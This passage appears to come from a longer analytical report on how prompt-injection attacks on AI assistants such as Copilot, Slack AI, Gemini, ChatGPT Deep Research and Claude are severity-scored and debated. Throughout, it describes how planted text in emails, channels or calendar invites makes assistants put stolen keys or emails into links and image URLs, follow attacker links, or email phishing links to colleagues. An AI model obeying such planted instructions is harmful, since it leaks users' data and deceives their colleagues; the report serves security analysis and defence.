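The sum is 7.482, and CVSS always rounds up to the next tenth, so the score is 7.5, which is rated high. If a user has to act, such as by clicking, the last factor becomes 0.62 and exploitability falls to 2.835. The sum is then 6.430, which rounds up to 6.5 and is rated medium.

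Two Copilot flaws from 2026 show the same difference. Microsoft rated a flaw that needed no user interaction at 7.5 (reproduced in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-26164*, 2026). It rated SearchLeak, the Varonis attack that began with a click on a pre-filled prompt link, at 6.5 (reproduced in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-42824*, 2026). Microsoft gave the two flaws the same value on every metric except user interaction.

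FIRST explains that its committee sorted real vulnerabilities into severity groups, then worked with the consultancy Deloitte & Touche to adjust the formula until it matched those groups. The figure of 0.62 came from that process and is not an estimate that 62% of people click. A required click therefore cuts exploitability by 27% whatever the lure, although the hospital's phishing tests showed that click rates vary widely with the story. Before rounding, a required click lowers a score by at most about 1.1 points.

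### None, passive or active

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) replaced the yes-or-no choice with three levels. "None" still means that only the attacker has to act. "Passive" covers limited, involuntary interaction, such as visiting a website that an attacker has tampered with. "Active" covers "specific, conscious interactions" with the vulnerable system and the attacker's payload, such as accepting a prompt or dismissing a security warning.

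Clicking a link that the assistant wrote fits "active" best, because opening it is deliberate even though the user may not know that an attacker chose it. Approving a tool call is also active, since FIRST's examples include accepting prompts. Asking for a summary of a poisoned email is closer to visiting the tampered website, so it is passive. Thanking Gemini when "thanks" is the trigger is also passive, because the user is only being polite.

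This describes these attacks better than the usual division into zero-click and one-click. But Microsoft's records for the 2026 Copilot flaws still give CVSS 3.1 scores, which treat saying "thanks" the same as clicking a strange link, if the analyst counts the "thanks" as user interaction at all.

### EchoLeak, the zero-click comparison

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), the Copilot attack that Aim Labs found in January 2025, has a severity score of 9.3. It needed no click because it put the stolen data into the URL of an image, which the victim's software requested automatically. The earlier Copilot attack with invisible characters needed a click because it put the data into a link. Microsoft fixed that attack in July 2024, according to *Trust No AI* (2024).

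An agent that browses the web can also open the attacker's address without a click from the user. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. Hidden text in an email told the agent to find sensitive mail and include it in a request to the attacker's address. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser and their company's monitoring might show no trace of it. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and a fix followed in early August.

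Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces Microsoft's rating of EchoLeak. Microsoft judged that the attack needed no user interaction, exposed confidential data to a high degree and damaged integrity to a low degree. It also recorded a change of scope, which means that a flaw in one component harms something that a different component is supposed to protect. A change of scope brings in a longer formula:

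1. The combined loss is 1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.22) = 0.6568.
2. Impact is 7.52 × (0.6568 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.6568 − 0.02)¹⁵ = 4.717.
3. The score is 1.08 × (4.717 + 3.887) = 9.29, which rounds up to 9.3.

If the same attack had needed a click, the last line would be 1.08 × (4.717 + 2.835) = 8.16, which rounds up to 8.2. EchoLeak would have been rated high severity instead of critical.

The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs, scored EchoLeak separately. Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows that NVD also rated the attack as needing no user interaction, but found no change of scope and no impact on integrity, for a score of 7.5. The two scores differ by 1.8 points, which is more than a required click would have changed either one.

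Both scores can be disputed because the victim still had to ask Copilot a question before anything happened. FIRST's user-interaction metric records whether another user "must participate in some manner", and its value "none" is for flaws that an attacker can exploit without any user's interaction. Read literally, this definition rules out "none" for EchoLeak, which should then have scored 8.2. But people install Copilot to ask it questions, so an attacker can count on a question much as he can count on a mail server being switched on. Microsoft and NVD both took this view. It is reasonable for an employee who uses Copilot every day, but much less so for one who has hardly opened it. Version 3.1 has no value in between, though the "passive" level in version 4.0 would fit.

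### Three ratings for SearchLeak

Severity raters disagreed about whether SearchLeak needed a click. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* reports that Microsoft cited the required click to explain its severity score of 6.5, while NVD gave the flaw 7.5 because it judged that no user interaction was needed. NVD's judgement is hard to defend, since the attack began when the victim opened a link. NVD's analysts may have relied on Microsoft's short public description, which does not mention a click. Microsoft also rated the flaw critical under its own severity system, according to The Next Web.

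The 6.5 score depends on several judgements, including whether the attack needs a click. The table shows the score recalculated with the version 3.1 formula after changing one judgement at a time, or two together in the last row.

| Change to Microsoft's rating of SearchLeak | Score | Band |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 | Medium |
| No user interaction, as NVD judged | 7.5 | High |
| Success depends on conditions the attacker doesn't control | 5.3 | Medium |
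| The attacker gets only limited data | 4.3 | Medium |
| Scope and integrity rated as Microsoft rated them for EchoLeak | 8.2 | High |

The row about conditions beyond the attacker's control matters for every attack on a language model, because models don't follow planted text every time, as the Gray Swan competition showed. Microsoft still rated the complexity of all three Copilot flaws as low, which in FIRST's terms means the attacker "can expect repeatable success". Analysts can justify that rating because FIRST tells them to assume an attacker who already knows the target's weaknesses and default defences. But a rating based on that assumption can't also show how often an ordinary attacker would fail.

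Microsoft's judgement about the data is also arguable. The SearchLeak demonstration leaked the title of one email. FIRST allows a high rating for a small leak if the information does direct and serious harm, such as an administrator's password. A sign-in code might qualify if the attacker can use it in time. Rating the loss as low instead would lower the score by 2.2 points, about twice the effect of the click.

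### Microsoft's own scale for AI systems

Microsoft also publishes a severity classification for AI systems. The November 2024 version rates an injection "Critical" if it lets an attacker take another user's data or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf with no user interaction (for example, "zero click"). If the injection needs some interaction, such as "one or more clicks", the rating is one grade lower, "Important". Microsoft classes an injection that only changes what the model writes as a "content-related issue" and assesses it separately under its responsible AI principles.

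Under these rules, SearchLeak should have been rated Important because it needed a click, but Microsoft rated it Critical in June 2026. Microsoft may have either changed the classification, which it reserves the right to do at any time, or used its discretion. It calls the categories guidelines and says it also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit, and an attack that needs one click on a genuine microsoft.com link is very easy. In either case, needing a click no longer guaranteed a lower rating in practice.

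The boundary between Important and "content-related" is more troubling for attacks like the one on Maria. If the planted text puts her sign-in code into a link, the injection leaks data with one click and is Important. If the link only leads to a fake sign-in page, the injection has changed only the assistant's text, so the scale's wording probably makes it a content-related issue. Yet an attacker who gets her password can read her whole mailbox. The false task to change a supplier's bank details would fall into the same category, although it could cost her company more than a leaked email. Microsoft has a reason to draw the line there, because the product itself leaks no data in these cases and any email can contain the same lie. But the scale doesn't account for the trust that people place in an assistant's answer.

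### Google's reward rules and the Gemini memory attack

Google pays outside researchers who report flaws in its products, and the reward depends partly on what the user must do for the attack to work. Under its February 2025 rules, reports of "bugs requiring exceedingly unlikely user interaction" usually earn no money. Google's example is an attack in which the victim has to type the attacker's code into Google Maps by hand and then double-click an error message. A flaw that needs "significant user interaction" can still earn a reward, but the reward drops by a fixed step, for example from $5,000 to $3,133.70. Google can also lower the reward if it thinks nobody could exploit the flaw in practice.

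A click on a link in an assistant's answer and a "yes" in a chat are both far more likely than Google's example. Google also paid Tenable for the Gemini search-history attack, which required the victim to visit the attacker's page and later click a link, so it did not treat those two ordinary acts as exceedingly unlikely. The general rules are only a guide to how Google judged the Gemini reports, because the program has separate rules for abuse and the team that handled the calendar attacks dealt with both abuse and AI. Google introduced reward categories for AI in October 2025, after it had dealt with the memory and calendar attacks.

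Google classified Rehberger's memory attack, in which a reply in the chat made Gemini save false facts, as an abuse-related risk with low likelihood and low impact, according to Embrace The Red. Rehberger does not explain Google's reasoning, but the attack's limits may have contributed to the rating. It needed an upload as well as a reply, it worked only on paying subscribers, and the victim could delete the false memory.

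Rehberger accepts that the attack is partly social engineering, meaning it works by tricking a person. But he thinks getting a user to continue the conversation is "probably not that difficult", and that injections might also arrive through email attachments or shared documents. He expects the attack to become more likely as models handle longer texts, because users are less likely to notice an instruction buried in a long answer. On impact, he replies that a false memory can still significantly harm an individual user by influencing later answers and decisions.

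Google and Rehberger disagree less than they appear to, because Google is ranking this flaw against every other flaw in its products, across all its users, while Rehberger is describing what happens to one subscriber. An attack that works on a few subscribers at a time ranks low by Google's measure. Rehberger also showed only joke memories, and Google's general rules base impact on what the researcher demonstrates, although elsewhere in them Google promises to consider the maximum impact. Google was probably right that the whole attack is unlikely, since few people will upload a stranger's document, but Rehberger was right that getting the user to reply is the easy part. Google's rating of low impact is harder to defend. An analyst who scored the attack with CVSS, assuming one user action and a low loss of integrity, would get 4.3, which is medium.

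The low rating did not rule out a fix, because the ticket left that decision to the product team.

### Scoring likelihood and impact in "Invitation Is All You Need"

CVSS combines ease of attack and harm into one number from the start. Nassi and colleagues instead used a threat analysis and risk assessment, in which an organisation lists the threats to its assets and ranks them. They adapted it from ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for cars that weighs the harm an attack would do against how feasible it is. A car standard suits their subject because some of their 14 scenarios have physical effects, such as opening a window or switching on a boiler.

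On their project page, the researchers rate 73% of the threats they analysed as high or critical. No whole number of the 14 scenarios gives 73%, but 8 out of 11 does, so they may have grouped some scenarios or left some out. After Google deployed its defences, they reassessed the threats and rated the risk very low to medium.

These ratings are much higher than Google's rating of the memory attack, although both consider likelihood and impact. Part of the difference is in the attacks themselves, since a calendar invitation reaches the victim without an upload and people routinely ask about their week's events. The rest is a matter of judgement, and researchers benefit when a flaw looks serious, while a vendor benefits when it looks minor. The researchers did lower their ratings after the fix, which makes them more credible because it left them with a less dramatic result.

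The drop in ratings after Google's changes also shows an advantage over CVSS. An open window does the same harm before and after those changes, so most of the drop must come from lower likelihood. A CVSS base score does not change when a vendor fixes a flaw. Version 3.1 has optional metrics that change over time, but an official fix only multiplies the score by 0.95. Microsoft's EchoLeak record uses these metrics to mark the exploit as unproven and the fix as official. This lowers the score from 9.3 to 8.1, but people quote the 9.3.

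A rating that depends on defences is only as reliable as the tests of those defences. Google said it had rerun the researchers' prompts with many variations and confirmed that its protections were robust. In the month the paper appeared, SafeBreach reported the voice-assistant attack that got past those protections, so the lower rating was too optimistic for that attack.

### Older web flaws that need a click

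For decades, software companies have rated flaws that need a click. The best-known is cross-site scripting (XSS), in which an attacker's script runs in someone else's browser as if it belonged to a trusted website. In reflected XSS, the script is part of a link. When the victim clicks the link, the site copies part of the address into the page without checking it, and the browser runs the script. In stored XSS, the attacker leaves the script on the site itself, for example in a comment, and it runs for everyone who opens the page.

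Pre-filled prompt links work like reflected XSS, because the attacker's text travels in the address and the site runs it. An injection in an email or shared document resembles stored XSS, because the attacker leaves it where the victim will later load it. According to Taler, SearchLeak depended on two classic web bugs as well as a pre-filled prompt.

In CVSS 4.0, FIRST gives reflected XSS as an example of active interaction and most stored XSS as passive. A user of the wiki software XWiki reports in *Subsequent system impact/changed scope in CVSS calculation for security advisories* that FIRST's worked example rates the harm to confidentiality and integrity as low, because the attacker can read and change data in one user's browser. With those ratings, a required click and a change of scope, the CVSS 3.1 formula gives a score of 6.1. That is close to SearchLeak's 6.5, although SearchLeak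 could search all the mail and company files an employee could open.

Companies still take XSS seriously despite its medium score. In its 2025 rules, Google offered $10,000 for an ordinary XSS flaw on its normal services, $15,000 for one that could disclose particularly sensitive data and $20,000 for one that could let an attacker take over an account. These amounts already take into account that the victim usually has to open a page. Google offered less when the attack was much harder to carry out. In its example of an XSS flaw that works only after a million requests, on a site belonging to a company it had acquired, even an excellent report earned $300.

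Developers fix XSS in the website, not by teaching people to avoid links. The site converts the attacker's text into harmless characters, so the browser displays the script instead of running it. Controls on an assistant's output take the same approach. *Trust No AI* reports that Google stopped making links clickable in its log summaries and that Amazon did something similar for its business assistant, Amazon Q. The approach protects an assistant less fully than a web page, because a script can't run on a page that converts its text properly, whereas an assistant that no longer displays links still follows the planted text.

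Google doesn't usually pay for reports of a related flaw, in which a link on a Google address forwards the visitor to another site. Google reasons that the browser's address bar shows people where they have arrived. Checking the address bar before typing a password can protect a user from a fake sign-in page, but not from a link that contains stolen data, because the click itself sends the data.

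### What a single score hides

*Measuring the severity of vulnerabilities*, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), notes that CVSS version 3.1 was meant to make clear that CVSS measures severity, not risk. Companies should therefore not use the base score alone to decide what to fix, since it covers only the properties of a flaw that are the same everywhere and leaves out each company's circumstances.

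CVSS lets each company adjust a score to its own circumstances. If a leak of confidential data would be catastrophic for the company, as it might be for a law firm, SearchLeak's score rises from 6.5 to 8.3. If a leak would do little harm, as might be true for a restaurant, the score falls to 4.7. Both adjustments change only the importance of the data and keep Microsoft's other published judgements.

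The formula leaves out some of what matters most about these attacks. It has no value for how long the harm lasts, so a false memory that stays for months scores the same as one that disappears with the conversation. It also has no value for how convincing the lure is. A company that sends its staff test emails knows roughly how many people click and which stories work best, but all it can record about the click is whether the attack needs a user to act and, in version 4.0, whether that act is passive or active.

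## Why do security commentators disagree about whether these attacks are far-fetched?

Severity scales don't measure how likely people are to click, so vendors, researchers and readers have to judge that for themselves. The best-documented disagreement is about Slack AI, where a message planted in a public channel could make the assistant put an employee's private API key into a link.

### The dispute over Slack AI

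PromptArmor reported the attack on August 14, 2024. Slack's security team asked for more information the next day and asked another question on August 16. PromptArmor sent videos and screenshots and said it planned to publish. On August 19, Slack replied that the evidence was insufficient. According to Slack, the first video showed a user asking for information that was already in a public channel, which every member of a workspace can search, and this was "intended behavior."

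Slack was right that employees could find public messages through search, but PromptArmor had complained that a public message could steer the assistant while the assistant was also reading a private one. A citation may have misled Slack's reviewers, who pointed to the reference shown in the video. In PromptArmor's phishing test, Slack AI cited the attacker's channel, and anyone who took that channel for the answer's source would have thought the answer was an ordinary search result.

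On August 20, the day PromptArmor published, Willison concluded from Slack's reply that the company did "not yet understand the nature and severity of this problem". PromptArmor was milder, praising Slack's quick responses and blaming the misunderstanding on how new prompt injection was.

Slack patched the flaw that same day. In a public statement, it conceded that an attack was possible "under very limited and specific circumstances", having seen no flaw less than two days earlier. In ITPro's *Hackers could dupe Slack's AI features to expose private channel messages*, a spokesperson similarly described an attacker tricking a colleague "into sharing sensitive data by crafting a phishing link". The word "sharing" overstates the victim's part, since the employee only clicked and Slack AI had already put the key in the link. SC Media asked Slack whether attackers could also plant instructions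 in uploaded files, but got no answer. An attacker who used files might not have needed an account in the workspace, and that requirement was the main reason for calling the circumstances limited.

Some readers who commented on Slashdot's *Slack AI Can Be Tricked Into Leaking Data From Private Channels* (2024) had doubts too, but mostly about Slack's product, and none of them called the attack far-fetched. One expected such services to need ten years or more to become reasonably secure. Ed Tice feared that a model trained on a company's messages would repeat its few experts almost word for word, but the attack did not depend on training. A reader called mukundajohnson proposed the rule that if a process has access to data, so does anyone who uses the process, but the attack showed the employee only what the employee was allowed to read. Another reader came closer to the problem by suggesting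 that software should label each piece of data with its origin and carry the label through every step, which is roughly how the CaMeL defence works.

### The two cases

Sceptics still have a good case. The Slack AI attack needed seven things to be true at once, and if each had an even chance, all seven would hold about once in 128 attempts. The last was a click on a deceptive link, which ordinary phishing also relies on, and phishing doesn't need a language model. An attacker with an account in the workspace could instead message the victim under a colleague's name. More than three years after the first full account of indirect prompt injection, Darktrace knew of only a handful of documented victims.

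People who take the attacks seriously argue that attackers lose little by trying. An attempt takes minutes to write, and a planted message can still work months later, when somebody asks the right question. The lure appears in an answer the victim requested, in the assistant's usual style. Mail filters don't check the finished link, because the assistant writes it after the email has arrived. The same planted text becomes more dangerous each time a vendor connects the assistant to more data.

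### How many conditions are left to chance

The figure of 1 in 128 comes from giving every condition a 50% chance, which is wrong for most of them. An attacker who has an account in a Slack workspace can find out whether the company uses Slack AI and whether members can post in public channels. If his account includes Slack AI, he can also test the attack by saving an invented key in his own private channel, posting the planted message and asking for the key. He can then see whether the model copies the key correctly and whether Slack displays a working link.

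The attack still depends on three conditions the attacker cannot check: the victim has stored something worth stealing, asks for it, and clicks. If each has even odds, the chance of all three is 1 in 8. Those odds are also invented. Few employees ask for a stored key in any given week, but the attacker does not have to be present when one does.

Unlike a person's choices, flaws in a product also don't vary from one attempt to the next. CPO Magazine's *“SearchLeak” Copilot Vulnerability Chain* describes three weaknesses that would cause little concern separately but together let an attacker steal data. Finding such a combination takes skill. Varonis's work on CoSnitch was "not a straightforward process", according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot*. But only the discoverer has to do that work. The flaws then stay in place for everyone who uses the finished link, until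 the vendor repairs one of them. A long chain is therefore easier to break than a short one.

These attacks can sometimes work without a click. Chat programs such as Slack and Discord fetch any address that someone posts, to show a title and a preview image. Willison (2024), in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, passes on Rehberger's warning that a chatbot with access to private data could post a link containing that data, and fetching the preview would send it to the attacker before anybody clicked. Developers whose apps post to Slack can turn the previews off. The warning concerns chatbots that post into a conversation, so it does not show that Slack AI's own answers leaked data this way.

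The claim that attempts are easy to make holds better for writing them than for delivering them. In a public Microsoft contest, more than 800 people wrote over 370,000 prompts, or about 460 each, to try to get past defences against prompt injection. They risked nothing by failing, but a real attacker would have to fail mostly in private to avoid attention.

### What the injection adds to ordinary phishing

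IT Brew's *A Wiki-Slack discovery highlights need to be suspicious* (2023) reports a Slack executive's argument that such attacks add little, though the executive was responding to a different trick. Keegan Keplinger of the security company eSentire had found that copying text from Wikipedia into Slack could accidentally create a link. If one paragraph ended in "form" and the next began with "in", Slack might join them into the address form.in, which an attacker could own. Larkin Ryder, Slack's senior director of product security, replied that an attacker could just as well send the victim a malicious link directly, so the trick "does not pose significant incremental risk".

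Ryder's test is fair for prompt injection too, and the result depends on what the link does. If the link only leads to a fake sign-in page, the attacker could have emailed the same link, and the only advantage of the planted text is a better place to put it.

The argument fails if the link carries stolen data. An attacker cannot send an employee a link containing the employee's API key, because the attacker does not have the key. PromptArmor stresses that the planted message makes the model carry out an operation rather than asking the victim for the key. To get the key by ordinary phishing, the attacker would have to persuade the employee to look it up and paste it into a web page.

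Logue's attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot shows the difference even more clearly. According to Cyber Security News, the address behind the fake login button already contained the victim's emails. A fake web page is unlikely to get anyone to type out a week of emails. Attacks that require no typing also catch more victims, since far more people at the American university clicked on test emails than went on to enter a password.

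A password stolen through ordinary phishing may open the whole mailbox, unless a second sign-in check stops the thief, whereas one link in a prompt injection attack can carry only a few thousand characters. Phishing may also be getting cheaper. *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (2026) tested scam emails on 101 participants, comparing messages written by people, by a language model alone and by a model with human help. The researchers expect the threat to grow because phishing suits automation so well. An attacker who can have a model write a personal email to every employee has less need to search for flaws in Copilot.

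Keplinger says attackers might still want to move away from email because companies watch it closely and many employees have learned to hover over links and compare the sender's name with the address. He and his colleagues had seen fewer attacks by email and more through the browser, though they had not seen criminals use the Wikipedia trick. The security company Netskope measured a similar shift in early 2023, when 55% of the malware that people downloaded from the web came from popular cloud apps, up from 35% a year earlier. These numbers don't cover AI assistants, but they suggest that attackers move to places where people are less suspicious.

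The point about mail filters is true but easily overstated. PromptArmor's planted message contained the attacker's full web address, so if it had arrived by email, a filter could have blocked it if the address was on a list of dangerous sites. A newly registered address would not be on the list, and an attacker could also disguise the address. Reprompt was harder to spot because it used a genuine Microsoft link, and Taler concludes that security tools on the victim's computer cannot detect the theft. But most people who use the consumer version of Copilot, the only version Reprompt affected, have no company filter.

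No one has tested whether people trust the assistant more than a stranger's email. Exploiting trust is easier to demonstrate when the assistant can send messages. Microsoft describes an assistant that an attacker tricks into emailing phishing links to the user's colleagues. These emails pass the usual checks for forged senders because they come from the user's account. Ordinary phishers would have to break into the account first to do this.

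### Attackers who already have access

The argument about insiders is strong against the Slack AI demonstration. A malicious employee who plants a message in a public channel leaves evidence there under a real account name, and SC Media notes that anyone in the workspace could come across it. An outsider who has taken over an employee's account could more easily write to a colleague as that employee and ask for the key, and many colleagues would send it.

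With the injection, the attacker doesn't have to know who holds the secret or talk to anybody who might become suspicious and phone the real employee. PromptArmor also cites leaks from Disney, Uber, EA and Twitter that involved Slack as evidence that insiders are a real problem. But those leaks happened without any help from an AI assistant, which suggests that insiders may not need prompt injection.

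UC Today's *Microsoft Closes Critical Copilot Attack Path* quotes Artur Bagiryan of PwC Singapore, commenting on SearchLeak, as saying that an attacker "always looks for the shortest and quietest attack path". For an attacker targeting a colleague in the same workspace, the shortest path is usually a direct message, though going through the assistant may be quieter. The argument about insiders does not apply to attacks on Copilot or Gemini that start with an email or a calendar invitation, because the attacker needs no account at the victim's company.

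### Few victims so far, but more access

The shortage of confirmed victims is the sceptics' best evidence about the present. Poor records weaken that evidence, as the discussion of vendors' logs showed, and customers have trouble searching their own logs. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) notes that administrators can collect records of what people and agents do with Copilot, but asks what they would look for. The one record in which an agent sends 500 customers' details to a stranger would be hard to find. Thefts could therefore stay hidden, but that is no reason to think there have been many.

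The security company Zenity built a copy of an agent that the consultancy McKinsey had made with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. An email with planted instructions made the agent reply to the attacker with customer data from Salesforce, a sales database, without anyone clicking. Microsoft fixed the flaw in late April 2025, but Zenity warned that attackers could reword the instructions to get past the kind of filter Microsoft used.

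Fears about the future mostly concern agents like this one. In Fortune (2025), Gruss of Aim, the company that found EchoLeak, said he "would be terrified" if he led a company introducing AI agents now. He compared their design with older software flaws that caused 20 or 30 years of trouble. His warning supports the view that prompt injection as a whole is becoming more dangerous, but it is weaker evidence about attacks that need a click, because attackers will have fewer reasons to involve the user as assistants do more on their own.

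Some newer attacks fall in between. Willison's *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* includes a May 2026 entry on Copilot Cowork, a Microsoft agent that could email its own user without asking for approval. Planted instructions could make it send an email containing images that passed data to the attacker when the user opened the email. The data could include links for downloading the user's OneDrive files without signing in. The user only had to open a message from their own assistant.

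Defences are improving, though they still have holes. Anthropic allowed its assistant Claude to open only addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, which stops it from putting stolen data into an address it makes up. Ayush Paul found that Claude could also follow links on pages it had already opened. He built a site with a page for each letter of the alphabet, like Rehberger's idea of one page for each digit, and told Claude to spell out the user's name by following the links. This revealed the user's name, home city and employer, and Anthropic then fixed the flaw.

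### Answers to different questions

Much of the disagreement is about whether to count the average loss or the worst possible one. If each of the 15 victims in the earlier example of 10,000 emails loses €200, the total is €3,000. A single email to a finance director who can transfer €2 million, with the same 0.15% chance of success, also has an expected loss of €3,000. Somebody who compares averages will find both cases trivial next to ordinary fraud, but the finance director's employer cares more about whether it could survive losing €2 million.

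The speakers are also judging different things. Slack's statement covered one flaw in one product, which it had just fixed, and "very limited" was defensible for an attack that required an account. Willison was writing about a whole class of products. He ended his comment by saying that anyone who builds on language models without a deep understanding of prompt injection will inevitably create such flaws. Slack's patch is not evidence against that general claim, but a Slack customer could not use the claim to judge how dangerous this flaw was.

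Commentators also disagree about what kind of failure to expect. Willison quotes an article in The Economist that compares AI engineers with the builders of Victorian England, who overbuilt because they could not trust the quality of their iron. On this view, a system can be safe enough even though its parts sometimes fail. Willison agrees that language models are unpredictable but thinks the comparison does not hold for security, because an attacker will deliberately look for the one failure in a hundred.

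An attack that needs a click has to fool both the model and the user. The attacker can rehearse against the model but can't privately test a particular person beforehand, so the click works as an extra layer of protection more in the way The Economist article suggests. This may be the best reason to think that attacks that need a click are less worrying than those that don't, though it doesn't make them far-fetched.

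### Who gains from each answer

PromptArmor sells security checks of the AI features in other companies' products, and its report on Slack AI ends with an advertisement for them. It published the report six days after first contacting Slack, whereas Google asked the researchers behind the Gemini calendar attacks for 90 days. PromptArmor argued that customers needed to know quickly so they could turn off the new file search. That was useful advice, but PromptArmor also benefited because the report was more newsworthy before the flaw was fixed.

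Aim had a similar interest in publicity but waited. According to Fortune, Microsoft tried to fix EchoLeak in April 2025 and found further problems in May, and Aim withheld its findings until the fix was complete, hoping other vendors would take notice. The delay makes Aim's account of the flaw more credible, but Gruss's "terrified" is still not a precise estimate of risk.

Vendors, for their part, decide which reports count as flaws and which earn a reward. The replies they give sound alike but commit them to different things:

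- "Intended behavior" means that the vendor sees nothing to fix. Slack gave this reply, and so did Google in 2025, according to one researcher, when he showed that planted text could steal data from Antigravity, its coding tool, through an image.
- "Known issue" means that the vendor accepts the problem. Cursor's makers used the phrase about a stolen access token and advised users to connect only to trusted sources. Google listed data theft by prompt injection in Antigravity as a known issue that it was working to fix, so new reports of it earned no reward.
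- A vendor may also have found the flaw itself. Anthropic gave this reason for not paying Paul.
- "Not a vulnerability" can mean that the result does no harm the vendor recognises. TecnetOne's *Copilot and Prompt Injection* reports that Microsoft gave this answer to John Russell, an engineer who had sent it four findings about Copilot. One of them exposed the operator's standing instructions to the model, which is a much smaller loss than a user's email.

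A refusal to pay is therefore poor evidence that an attack is unrealistic. A vendor that calls a flaw a known issue, for example, agrees with the researcher about the facts. Willison, who often criticises vendors, credits the email company Superhuman with treating a report as urgent and fixing the flaw.

Microsoft has interests on both sides. It benefits when outsiders regard flaws in Copilot as minor, but it also sells Prompt Shields to companies that build their own assistants, and those companies are more likely to buy it if they take the threat seriously. Microsoft says indirect prompt injection is among the most widely used techniques in the AI flaws reported to it, which serves the second interest. That statement describes reports, most of which presumably come from researchers, rather than attacks on customers.

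The writer at Office 365 for IT Pros sells a guide to Microsoft's software and has no obvious stake in either answer. The writer admits to being instinctively suspicious of security companies' reports, because too many are exaggerated to make the company look good, but took Zenity's seriously because Microsoft's own security team did. The writer still thought that stopping employees from building agents would be an overreaction, and preferred to limit who may build them and to check the agents before release. The vendor's reaction is a sensible way to judge whether a reported flaw is real, since a vendor that repairs a flaw can no longer easily claim that nothing was wrong. By that standard, PromptArmor was right about Slack AI, which Slack patched one day after calling the evidence insufficient. A repair is weaker evidence that an attack is likely, because vendors also fix flaws that few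 criminals would bother to use.
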